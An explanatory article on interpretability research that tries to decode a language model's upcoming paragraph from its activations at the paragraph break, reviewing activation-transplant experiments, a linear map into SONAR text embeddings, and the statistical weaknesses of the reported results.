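# Reading the next paragraph from a language model's activations at paragraph breaks

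## What a paragraph break is inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it finishes a paragraph, it usually writes a blank line before starting the next. Since 2024, a few researchers have examined the network's internal state at that blank line to find out how much of the next paragraph they can read there before the model writes it. This work belongs to interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) express the hope that people could use it to monitor a model's output before the model writes it. The experiments use small open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect.

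### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or stretches of white space from a fixed list. The list for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has about 256,000 tokens, according to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token on the list. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

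Suppose a prompt asks for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about monster trucks, a pair of topics that Pochinkov and colleagues used. An invented answer might run:

> Cleaning a house goes faster one room at a time. Start at the top, dust the shelves, and leave the floors for last.
>
> Monster trucks are pickups on tyres more than five feet tall. Drivers race them over dirt ramps and crush old cars for a crowd.

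Each token in this text has its own position, and at each position the network keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters the vector has 3,584 numbers. It starts out as an embedding, which the network looks up for the token itself, and then passes through 42 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so after *L* layers the vector at a position is

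*r* = *e* + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*ₗ + *m*ₗ)

where *e* is the embedding and each *a* and *m* is what one layer's attention and MLP contributed. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation, in what follows, is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token.

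Information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. Later positions always get a weight of zero, so the activations at a position depend only on the text up to that position. Later positions can still use what the network computes there. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream at a position often stores information about other tokens, and the paragraph experiments explore this possibility.

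### The blank line as a place to look

The blank line in the example is two newline characters in a row, written "\n\n". At that position, the paragraph about cleaning is over and the model has not yet written anything about trucks. If a researcher finds information about trucks in the activations there, it must come from the network's processing of the prompt and the first paragraph. The same finding a few words later would be much less informative, because the text would already contain "Monster trucks". Every token of the second paragraph can also attend to the blank line.

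There is some evidence that texts of this kind also divide at the paragraph break inside the network. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2 9B write 1,000 texts, fifty on each of twenty pairs of topics, and summed the attention weights of all heads around the change of topic. Tokens attended almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. The second paragraph may therefore get its subject from the break. It could also get it from the prompt, which names the subject, since attention to the prompt from a few heads would barely show in a sum over all of them.

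*SepLLM* (2024) argues more generally that punctuation stores information. The paper trained models in which each token could attend only to its near neighbours, the first tokens of the text, and separators such as commas and full stops. The models therefore had to store the information from each stretch of text in the separator that ends it. The paper argues that ordinary models do something similar without special training. But a summary of the preceding text would not reveal the topic of an unrelated paragraph that follows.

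Most paragraph breaks also mark a smaller change of subject than the one in the example. Retkowski and Waibel (2025) note in *Paragraph Segmentation Revisited* that there is no single agreed definition of a paragraph, and that writers also insert breaks for style, length or readability. In the TED talk transcripts they collected, paragraphs average 4.4 sentences, so a talk on one subject has dozens of them. The 2024 experiment avoided this problem by requiring two unrelated topics. The 2025 work used more ordinary text and counted anything between two blank lines as a paragraph, including headings such as "Expected outcomes:". When neighbouring paragraphs share a subject, naming the subject of the next one is weak evidence that a decoder can read that paragraph from the activations.

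Models also differ in how they encode the break. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, merges the full stop and the blank line into one token, and so does Qwen 2.5, while Gemma 3 keeps them apart, as Retkowski and Waibel found. Gemma 2 keeps them apart as well. Slightly simplified, the end of the first paragraph in the example looks like this:

| Model | Tokens around the break |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | "last", then ".", then "\n\n", then "Monster" |
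| Llama 3 | "last", then ".\n\n", then "Monster" |

With Gemma 2, a researcher can compare the activations at the full stop, where the paragraph might still continue, with those at the blank line. This isn't possible with Llama 3, because the same token ends both the sentence and the paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, so they switched to Gemma 2 9B to follow the information token by token. The token before the break is also different: it is a full stop in Gemma 2 and a word in Llama 3. Here, "double-newline token" means either the separate or the merged form.

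### Why a next-token predictor might carry later text

Developers train a language model on existing text. At every position, the training procedure computes a loss, a penalty that is large if the model gave the true next token a low probability. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of these losses. (For Gemma 2 9B, the target was a larger model's probabilities for the next token, but the loss still has one term per position.) The loss at the blank line concerns only the next token, "Monster", so it is not obvious why the activations there should hold anything about ramps or crushed cars.

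Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps predict the next token, which happens to help at later positions too.

Attention makes pre-caching possible. A later position *j* draws on the activations at an earlier position *i*, so the loss at *j* depends partly on what the network computed at *i*, and training adjusts the computation at *i* to reduce the loss at *j*. Wu and colleagues trained models without this adjustment, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training doesn't reward preparation, so later positions can use only breadcrumbs. The difference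 in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much preparation helps.

On an artificial numerical task, designed so that early computation helps later, ordinary training succeeded almost perfectly, while myopic training did little better than a model that always answers zero. So networks of this type can learn to pre-cache. On English text, a small model with the GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions. The model therefore kept nearly all the benefit of context without preparation. The gap between ordinary and myopic training mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. However, all these models were trained on sequences of 64 tokens, about the length of the two-paragraph example above, so the experiment provides little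 evidence about preparation for a whole paragraph.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a much wider gap, 2.53 against 3.29. Myopic training left syntactic features, such as parts of speech, almost intact, so they conclude that coherent text needs pre-caching but simple syntax does not. The gap may be wider partly because, as they describe it, their method also stops later losses from training the weights that prepare earlier positions for attention, which Wu and colleagues had allowed.

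In a full-sized model, Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues found what they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They switched off individual features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and measured how much the predictions changed for the next token and for later ones. They then trained simple linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less to these maps than features that mattered for the next token. Because the maps covered only five tokens, the result may not hold for the subject of a paragraph.

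How far ahead a network computes also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on text from an artificial grammar, the computation before an output token relates mostly to the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths, it carries information about much later tokens.

Breadcrumbs would be enough to explain why the activations at the example's blank line contain information about monster trucks. To give "Monster" a high probability, the network has to represent in some way that trucks come next, and the same representation later helps it predict "pickups" and "ramps". Finding the subject in those activations therefore does not show that the network prepared for later words. A second paragraph that opened with "In conclusion" would be a harder test, because its first word carries almost no information about what follows.

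### From the next few tokens to the next paragraph

Before the paragraph experiments, Pal, Sun and colleagues tried to read future text from a single position in *Future Lens* (2023). They gave GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", which it continues with "New York City", and took the activation at the word "in" from one layer. They then copied this vector into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let the model continue. If the model produced "New York City", the vector must have held more than the next word.

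Ordinary prompts worked rather poorly for this. The best results came from a learned prompt, ten artificial vectors that the authors trained to draw out the coming tokens. With it, a single activation predicted the token after the next one with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. A baseline that used only counts of which token follows which reached 20.1%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas for the immediate next token it peaked at the last layer. The study looked no more than four tokens ahead. It tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably inflates the accuracy figures.

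A paragraph is a much larger target, and nobody expects to recover it word for word. In a post that preceded the 2025 paper *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov proposed testing whether the residual stream at the newline token holds significant information about the paragraph after it. *ParaScopes* generalizes this into a "decodability hypothesis", which counts a model as planning at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if someone can decode information about content of that scale from the activations before the model generates it. A decoder is any method that reconstructs the coming content better than chance. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so pre-caching and breadcrumbs both qualify. It is also a loose definition of planning, since stricter ones require that the model go on to use the information.

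Pochinkov and colleagues concede that a sufficiently complex decoder may infer a plan that is not there. Suppose the activations at a break record only that the last paragraph listed the causes of migraine. A decoder trained on thousands of health articles could correctly predict that treatment comes next, although the network had represented nothing about treatment. They also concede that a decoder's failure does not prove that a plan is absent, because a better decoder might have found it. In *Future Lens*, for example, at layer 14 and for one common type of word, an ordinary prompt recovered the token after next 19.2% of the time, while the learned prompt recovered it 51.9% of the time from the same activations.

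A stronger decoder misses less of the information in the activations, but it also guesses more. The first experiments on paragraph breaks avoided training a decoder by copying the activations of the double-newline token into an otherwise empty prompt and letting the same model continue generating text.

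## Transplanting the break token into an empty context

Pal and colleagues copied the vector from a single layer, while the first experiment on paragraph breaks copied the vectors from every layer at once. Both are cases of a general method for using a model to read a model's activations, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Patchscopes*.

### Reading an activation by patching it into another prompt

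A researcher runs a model on one text, the source prompt, and saves the activation at some position and layer. The researcher then runs a model on another text, the target prompt, overwrites one activation there with the saved one, and lets the model write on. In symbols:

*h*′(*i*′, *ℓ*′) ← *f*(*h*(*i*, *ℓ*))

Here *h*(*i*, *ℓ*) is the activation at position *i* and layer *ℓ* of the source run, and *h*′(*i*′, *ℓ*′) is the activation it replaces in the target run. The function *f* can transform the vector before it is inserted, for instance to fit it to a different model, but in the simplest case *f* leaves the vector unchanged.

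The target prompt steers what the model writes about the copied vector. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales" and the saved activation comes from the last word, "Wales". The target prompt lists a few names with short descriptions, such as Syria as a country in the Middle East and Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor. It ends in a placeholder, "x", which the saved activation overwrites. With an activation from layer 1 or 2, the open model Vicuna 13B continued with "Country in the United Kingdom". With one from layer 4 it described a royal title, and with one from layer 6 it described Diana herself. So by layer 6, the vector at "Wales" held information from the words before it.

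Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the model keeps computing after the copy and may add things that the vector didn't contain. The description of Diana, for example, included the years of her birth and death, which the model could have recalled after identifying her from the vector. But only the copied vector passes from the source prompt to the target run, so any effect of that prompt on the output must come through it.

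The paper also describes a problem with copying a single layer. If the vector goes in at layer 10, the placeholder's own activations remain in the layers below, and later tokens still attend to them there. This may be one reason that the descriptions in the experiment with names improved over about the first five layers and then slowly got worse. The paper suggests copying several layers together as a remedy.

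### The procedure at the paragraph break

Pochinkov and colleagues copied all of them. Their 2024 paper first checks that the network treats the two paragraphs differently. Apart from the attention weights, they compared the outputs of the attention layers at different positions. Over the first 18 layers, these outputs grew more alike within a paragraph and less alike across the break. From layer 30 on the difference faded, perhaps because both paragraphs have much the same form. Two unrelated topics could hardly fail to produce some such difference, and it doesn't tell us what the break itself contains. The main experiment tests that as follows:

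1. Gemma 2 9B receives a prompt that asks for a given number of words about one topic and then, after a blank line, for the same about another. The researchers also tell it to leave out headings and comments. It writes two paragraphs.
2. The researchers save the activations of the double-newline token between the paragraphs, at every layer.
3. They start a new run with an empty context, which consists of a token that marks the beginning of a text and a double newline. They overwrite the activations of this double newline with the saved ones, each at its own layer.
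4. The model writes on, and the researchers compare the result with the original second paragraph.

In the terms of *Patchscopes*, the source and target models are the same, *f* is the identity, and all layers are patched at once, with *ℓ*′ equal to *ℓ*. The target prompt is unusual because it contains no question or examples, so the model continues as if it had just finished a paragraph.

Suppose the second topic is monster trucks. In the original text, a token in the second paragraph can attend to the prompt, the paragraph about cleaning, the break, and the part of the second paragraph that is already there. After the transplant, it can attend only to the beginning-of-text token, the break, and the words written since. The beginning-of-text token precedes everything else, so its activations are the same in every text and carry no topic. If the model writes about trucks far more often than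 it would from an untouched empty context, the subject must have come from the break. (The prompt had named that subject, so the break may hold little more than a copy of it.)

Because the transplant covers every layer, an attention head that attends to the break reads the same vector there as it would in the original text. But its attention weights differ. They always add up to one, so the share that would have gone to the prompt and the first paragraph goes to the few remaining tokens instead. The experiment therefore measures how much information the model can get from the break when it has almost nothing else to use, which may well be more than it takes from the break in ordinary writing.

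### Why the transplant gives away the first word

Copying every layer includes copying the last one, which has an awkward consequence. To predict the next token, the model takes the final-layer activation at the current position, *h*(*L*), multiplies it by a matrix *W* with one row for each token on its list, and turns the results into probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*W* *h*(*L*))

The softmax function makes all the numbers positive and scales them to add up to one. It uses no other information, so a model with a transplanted break gives each possible first word of the new paragraph the same probability as in the original text. For example, if "Monster" was the likely first word in the original text, it is still the likely first word after the transplant.

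Once "Monster" is in the text, the model no longer needs the break. Its training data contains many sentences in which "trucks" follows "Monster", and from "Monster trucks" it can continue to tyres and ramps. The two paragraphs might therefore match closely even if the break contained only a prediction of one word.

Leaving out the final layer would probably not have helped much. In tests on four open models, Ghandeharioun and colleagues estimated a model's next-token prediction from activations at earlier layers. They conclude that even early layers usually carry that prediction, although their estimates from the first ten layers were poor.

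Pochinkov and colleagues instead gave the baseline a similar advantage. They had the model write from the empty context without a transplant, but supplied the first one or two tokens of the true second paragraph, which they call "cheat" tokens. One cheat token gives the baseline about the same head start as the transplant. In one respect it is slightly better, because it is the actual first token, while the transplant's first token is drawn at random from the original probabilities. Two cheat tokens give the baseline one more token than the transplant had.

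### How close the transplanted texts came

To compare paragraphs, the researchers used a text-embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2, which turns a passage into a single vector that represents its meaning. For two such vectors *a* and *b*, the cosine distance is

*d* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular, which for texts means roughly that they have nothing to do with each other. These are the distances to the original second paragraph over 1,000 texts:

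| Starting point | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.973 | 0.06 |
| Empty context and one true token | 0.616 | 0.293 |
| Empty context and two true tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Empty context with the transplanted break | 0.214 | 0.210 |

With neither the transplant nor any of the original paragraph's tokens, the model nearly always writes about something else. Transplanting the break token makes its output much closer to the original, closing most of the difference and far more of it than supplying the original's first token does. The break token's activations must therefore contain more than a prediction of the first word, at least for texts like these.

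The break token may not contain much more than the first two tokens of the next paragraph. The transplant lowers the mean distance by 0.759, and revealing two tokens lowers it by 0.670, or 88% as much. Pochinkov and colleagues similarly conclude that the first two tokens seem to hold most of the information, though not all. Two tokens are also enough to name many topics. The original paragraphs quoted in the paper all open with the name of their subject, as in "Renewable energy sources are". A break token that encodes the first two or three words of such a paragraph also encodes its topic.

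In a later post, Pochinkov and colleagues say that the prompts in the 2024 experiment told the model not to mention either topic explicitly, so that the first token would not reveal the topic. The 2024 paper describes no such instruction, and its results suggest there wasn't one, since two tokens could hardly bring the distance down to 0.303 if the paragraphs avoided naming their subject.

Pochinkov and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper that text-embedding models give too much weight to the first few tokens of a passage. The distance measure therefore probably makes texts that open like the original look closer to it than the rest of their content justifies. This bias benefits both the transplant and the revealed-token texts, but it makes it hard to tell from the distances how much of the whole paragraph was recovered.

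The 2024 experiment also didn't measure the best result a decoder could be expected to reach, which is the distance between two paragraphs Gemma writes from the same prompt. Two such paragraphs about monster trucks will differ somewhat. Without that number, 0.214 could be nearly perfect or still some way off. The standard deviation is as large as the mean, and distances can't fall far below zero, so many texts must have come very close to the original while some were far from it.

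### A thousand texts from twenty prompts

The transplant and two revealed tokens differ by 0.089, and the paper's *t*-test of that difference gives *t* = −8.79 and *p* = 3.19 × 10⁻¹⁸. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, so a value this small makes the result look beyond doubt.

A *t*-value is a difference divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the experiment. With 1,000 independent texts in each group, the standard deviations above give

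*t* = (0.214 − 0.303) / √(0.210²/1000 + 0.239²/1000) = −0.089 / 0.01006 ≈ −8.85

The small difference from −8.79 comes from rounding in the published means. The reported *p*-value also fits a test with 1,998 degrees of freedom (two groups of 1,000, minus one each), so the test evidently counted every text as a separate observation.

But the texts come from only twenty prompts, fifty from each. If two tokens are enough to identify one topic but not another, the results for all fifty texts about a topic will tend to be good or bad together, so the later texts add little information. Treating such texts as independent samples is called pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* illustrates it with two rats, each measured ten times, where the rats correspond to the prompts here and the measurements to the texts. An analysis that counts twenty independent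 measurements gives *p* = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, while one that counts two rats gives *p* = 0.287.

How much this matters depends on the correlation *ρ* between the distances of two texts from the same prompt. With fifty texts per prompt, the variance of each mean is larger than the simple calculation assumes by a factor of 1 + 49*ρ*, and *t* shrinks by the square root of that factor. The table starts from the reported *t* and, in every row but the first, uses 38 degrees of freedom for two groups of twenty prompts:

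| Correlation *ρ* | Variance factor | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −8.79 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | −3.62 | 0.0009 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | −2.22 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | −1.74 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 50 | −1.24 | 0.22 |

If the correlation *ρ* is above about 0.36, the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level. The published figures do not determine *ρ*, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours the most probable tokens, so fifty answers to one prompt probably resemble one another. The paper's two-dimensional map of the texts also shows a separate cluster for each prompt.

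The same issue arises in language model evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that repeated answers to one question are not independent. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when it accounted for this grouping as when it ignored it. A factor of three here would leave *t* near −2.9 and *p* a little below 0.01.

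A better analysis might recover some of the lost certainty. Both methods tried to reproduce the same paragraphs, so a topic that was hard for one was probably hard for the other, and comparing them prompt by prompt would remove that shared variation. The formula that Miller gives for paired comparisons is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 SE₁ SE₂ *r*)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two means and *r* is the correlation between the paired scores. Take the worst case, in which all fifty texts from a prompt score the same. If the two methods' scores for the twenty prompts had a correlation of 0.8, *t* would be about −2.75 and *p* about 0.01. With a correlation of 0.5, *p* would be about 0.09. Anyone with the original data could settle this in a few minutes.

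The comparison with one revealed token is much more reliable. The gap is 0.402, and even if we count only twenty observations in each group, *t* is about −5 and *p* is far below 0.001. This is good evidence that the break carried information beyond the first word for these topics. It also seems likely that the break did better than two revealed tokens, but the evidence for that is far weaker than you would expect from a *p*-value of 10⁻¹⁸.

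### Harder topics

If the break token encoded only the next word or two, the transplant should do worse on topics with longer names. Pochinkov and colleagues tried dozens of more complex topics but did not run the full experiment on them. They give a few examples without scores and conclude that the break token holds only enough information to capture part of a complex topic.

One original paragraph was on the topic "Alternative energy storage" and opened with those words. All three transplanted texts opened with "Alternative energy sources" and discussed solar panels, wind turbines and the like instead of storage. We would expect the same from a model given only the words "Alternative energy", since people write about sources of alternative energy far more often than about storing it. This case therefore gives no evidence that the break token carried information about anything beyond the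 next two words.

The transplant lost more information for the topic "Astrophysics recent findings". The original began by saying that astrophysics had recently made strides. Two of the transplanted texts began with "Recent advancements in artificial intelligence", and the third was about the growing use of AI in healthcare. The model still wrote a report on recent progress, but about a different field. AI in healthcare also appears under another topic, so it may be something that Gemma tends to write about when it has little information.

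That other topic, "Renewable energy sources", is the most interesting of the three. All three transplanted texts started with a disclaimer, "It is important to note that". Two of them continued with a full sentence of warnings about professional advice and then correctly named renewable energy, while the third went on to AI in healthcare. Nothing in the disclaimer of some twenty words hints at energy, so the model must have taken the topic from the transplanted break at that later point, and the first-word problem doesn't apply.

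The openings are puzzling, however. Copying the final layer should reproduce the original probabilities for the first word, but the quoted original starts with "Renewable" and all three transplants start with "It". The astrophysics texts show the same mismatch. Perhaps the quoted originals were unlikely draws, although those are rare at a temperature of 0.3. The paper calls the disclaimer case "very unusual" and offers no explanation.

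The researchers selected these few examples. They are consistent with the break passing on a rough idea of the subject, sometimes beyond the first words, but losing its specific details. The main experiment could not have detected this loss if its twenty topics were simple enough to name in two words.

It is also possible that the activations contained the missing details but the model failed to use them. The model was not trained on blank lines that encode a whole topic with no text before them. In their later post, Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the model often cannot retain the transplanted information, and they suggest amplifying the copied activations or generating several texts and keeping the best. When they applied the unmodified procedure to Llama 3.2 3B in 2025, under the name Continuation ParaScope, it did slightly worse than the baseline with five revealed tokens.

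## Mapping the break token to a text embedding and back into prose

Pochinkov and colleagues also built a decoder called the TAE ParaScope, where TAE stands for "text autoencoder". A trained map turns the activations at the break into one vector that represents the meaning of the coming paragraph, and a separate model turns this vector into text, so Llama doesn't have to write from a transplanted blank line.

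### Text embeddings with a decoder

Most text-embedding models would not work for this because they have an encoder, which turns text into a vector, but no decoder to turn a vector back into text. Developers train a model like all-mpnet-base-v2, which supplied the distances in the 2024 experiment, to give similar passages similar vectors. That is enough for comparing or searching texts. If a map predicted such a vector for the next paragraph, a researcher could find the most similar paragraph in a collection but could not generate a new one from the vector.

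Pochinkov's *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* covers several ways around this. One is vec2text, in which a second model guesses the text behind a vector, embeds its guess with the original encoder, and uses the difference between the two vectors to improve the guess, for up to fifty rounds. With an OpenAI embedding model, vec2text recovered 60% of 32-token passages word for word but only 8% of 128-token passages, and many paragraphs are longer than 128 tokens.

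A text autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder can reproduce a passage, at least roughly, from the encoder's vector alone. Pochinkov tried three systems on a paragraph that mentioned "SONAR, T5 Bottleneck, and Text2Vec". T5 Bottleneck returned these names as "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded". SONAR kept the names and made only small changes elsewhere, such as "coded" for "encoded". The paragraph experiments use SONAR.

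Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, of Meta and the French institute Inria, introduced the system in *SONAR* (2023), mainly for translation between 200 languages. Its 24-layer encoder computes a vector for every token of a passage, then averages these into one vector of 1,024 numbers. SONAR's decoder can attend only to this average, which stays the same for every word it writes, whereas the decoder in an ordinary translation system can attend to each token's vector.

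The training minimises a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(translation) + 0.1 *L*(distance) + 0.01 *L*(denoising)

The translation loss penalises errors when the decoder writes the passage in another language. The distance loss is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, so minimising it brings the two vectors closer. The denoising loss penalises errors in restoring a sentence from a damaged copy.

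Duquenne and colleagues gave reproducing the input very little weight in training because plain copying at full weight damaged the arrangement of the vectors. The version trained that way reproduced its input with an average score of almost 95 across the 200 languages on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. But for 15.9% of sentences, the nearest vector was not that of the translation, compared with 1.3% for training on translation alone. The final system keeps this error at 1.4% but scores only 41.7 on copying, and it tends to paraphrase. In one example, a professor who "cautioned" that research was in its "early days" became one who "warned" that it was in its "early stages", with all the names intact.

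This is probably a good compromise for reading a future paragraph, because the activations at a break are unlikely to determine its exact wording, and a vector that mostly records meaning is an easier target. SONAR is meant for sentences, but it accepts up to 512 tokens and reconstructs Llama's paragraphs well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the originals.

### A million texts by Llama

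To train the map, Pochinkov and colleagues needed many paragraph breaks, each paired with the paragraph that followed. They started with extracts from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes FineWeb, which comes from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, turned each extract into a writing request that specified a type of document, a title, a deliberately vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct then wrote the documents at a temperature of 0.3.

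Splitting one million documents at every double newline gave about ten million paragraphs. The researchers could pair Llama's activations at the break before each paragraph with that paragraph's SONAR vector. They trained the map on 100,000 of these pairs.

Llama generated the text itself at a low temperature, so the paragraph after each break is one it was likely to write. Running Llama over the original web pages would have taken much less computation, but a human writer might follow a paragraph on the causes of migraine with a story about an aunt. Llama would have been unlikely to predict that story, so its activations at the break could not contain it, and we would learn nothing from a decoder's failure to recover it.

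The drawback is that Llama's articles are rather formulaic. Many of its closing paragraphs, for instance, begin with "In conclusion" and call the subject complex. A map trained on such text can learn these patterns and produce a plausible final paragraph from little more than the subject and a sign that the article is ending.

### The linear map

The TAE ParaScope uses what each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream in the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers, rather than the residual stream itself. This gives 24 vectors of 3,072 numbers each, or 73,728 numbers per break.

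Some of these numbers vary far more than others, so the researchers standardise them. From each number they subtract its mean and then divide by its standard deviation, both of which they estimated from about 100,000 paragraphs. If *x* is the list of standardised numbers, the map is

*ẑ* = *W* *x*

where *ẑ* is the predicted SONAR vector and *W* is a matrix with 1,024 rows and 73,728 columns, which makes about 75 million weights. Training adjusts these weights to minimise the mean squared error over the 1,024 numbers,

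loss = [(*ẑ*₁ − *z*₁)² + (*ẑ*₂ − *z*₂)² + … + (*ẑ*₁₀₂₄ − *z*₁₀₂₄)²] / 1024

averaged over all training paragraphs. Here *z* is the SONAR vector of the true paragraph, also standardised. Training made ten passes through the data in batches of 1,024, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ that fell by a fifth after each pass. To decode a new break, the researchers compute *ẑ*, reverse the standardisation and give the result to SONAR's decoder.

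An earlier post on the project gives the number of inputs as 61,440, which would be 20 vectors instead of 24. It describes them in one place as the first half of the layers and in another as layers 16 to 27. Counting from zero, layers 16 to 27 are the last twelve, as in the paper, so "first half" looks like a slip. The 61,440 figure fits neither description, but it may come from a run with fewer layers. With 61,440 inputs, the map would have 63 million weights, which makes little practical difference.

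The map uses only what the last twelve layers add, so it misses anything that an earlier layer added and no later layer repeated. The transplant keeps this information. However, a map trained on all the layers did no better and took longer to train. The original map's inputs include the final layer, so it can use Llama's prediction of the first word, as the transplant can.

A linear map can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, which limits what it can derive by itself. But it could still predict that a paragraph on treatment comes next if one direction in the activations encodes that the last paragraph listed causes.

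### What the loss says about the prediction

The same post reports losses for this map and for a more complex one, an MLP with two hidden layers of 8,192 units each. Both used the 61,440 inputs:

| Map | Weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63 million | 0.750 | 0.784 | 22% |
| MLP | 579 million | 0.724 | 0.758 | 24% |

The last column is correct only if standardising gave each of the 1,024 target numbers a variance of 1. A map that ignored the activations and always predicted the average vector would then have a loss of 1, and a perfect map would have a loss of 0. The linear map's loss on held-out paragraphs is 0.784, so it explains 1 − 0.784 = 0.216 of the variance. The training loss is only slightly lower, so little of the map's training performance comes from memorising examples.

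The MLP has nine times as many weights as the linear map and explains another two or three percentage points. Its decoded paragraphs were not noticeably better, and its scores correlated strongly with the linear map's, so the two probably succeeded and failed on much the same paragraphs. If Llama stored much more about the next paragraph in a moderately complicated form, the MLP might have recovered it, though perhaps not with this amount of training.

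Some of the unexplained variance cannot be predicted from the activations, because Llama samples its words partly at random. One could measure this limit by having Llama write each paragraph many times and encoding every version. Without that measurement, we can't say whether 22% is a small or large part of the variance a decoder could explain.

The map explains 22% of the variance, but the share of meaning it recovers could be smaller or larger. The dataset counts headings as paragraphs, and the vector of a three-word heading presumably differs a good deal from that of a long paragraph, so the map could get part of its 22% just by predicting whether a heading comes next. Squared error also penalises every mistake in a SONAR vector, including some that don't affect the decoded text. In informal experiments with the system, participants in an AI safety course found that an English sentence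 and its Spanish translation have slightly different vectors, and that the difference is nearly the same for every sentence. Adding this difference to an English sentence's vector didn't change the decoded text.

### Why the decoded text repeats itself

Suppose that after some break, the next paragraph could be about migraine medication or about sleep, with equal probability, and that the map can't tell which. Call the two SONAR vectors *u* and *v*. The expected squared error of a prediction *ẑ* is

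½ |*ẑ* − *u*|² + ½ |*ẑ* − *v*|² = |*ẑ* − (*u* + *v*)/2|² + ¼ |*u* − *v*|²

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best choice is the midpoint, (*u* + *v*)/2. A prediction of either *u* or *v* would be exactly right half the time, but its expected error would be twice that of the midpoint. With more possible paragraphs, the best prediction is their average, weighted by probability. This average may not be close to the vector of any actual paragraph. For example, if *u* and *v* are perpendicular and equally long, the midpoint has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each.

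The map predicts a midpoint whenever it is uncertain, even if Llama isn't. For example, it would still predict the midpoint if the activations specified the paragraph on sleep in a form that a linear map couldn't extract.

*Modelling Trajectories Interim Results*, from a related project, describes what looks like the same tendency. The project's networks, which predicted future paragraphs from activations, gave much the same output whatever the input. A more complex network had a lower loss, but its outputs seemed to depend even less on the input.

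SONAR's decoder was trained on little that resembles such averages. In the last stage of training, Duquenne and colleagues had it decode random points between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. But those two vectors are close together and represent the same meaning, while the map averages over paragraphs with different content.

Pochinkov also tested how much error the decoder tolerates by adding random noise to SONAR vectors. In a comment on the literature review, he says that decoding began to break down when the noise was more than about half as long as the vector, or when the cosine similarity to the original fell below about 0.9. These limits agree, since perpendicular noise of half the length gives a cosine similarity of 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89. He describes the tests as small, and the results depended a lot on the text.

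The linear map's errors are probably larger than that. A loss of 0.784 means a typical error is √0.784 ≈ 0.89 times as long as the distance between a typical paragraph's vector and the average vector. Pochinkov compared the noise with the full length of the vector, which includes the part all paragraphs share. If we ignore the rescaling of individual dimensions, the map's errors would stay within his limit only if this shared part made up more than about two thirds of the squared length. The comparison is rough because random noise and averaging distort a vector in different ways.

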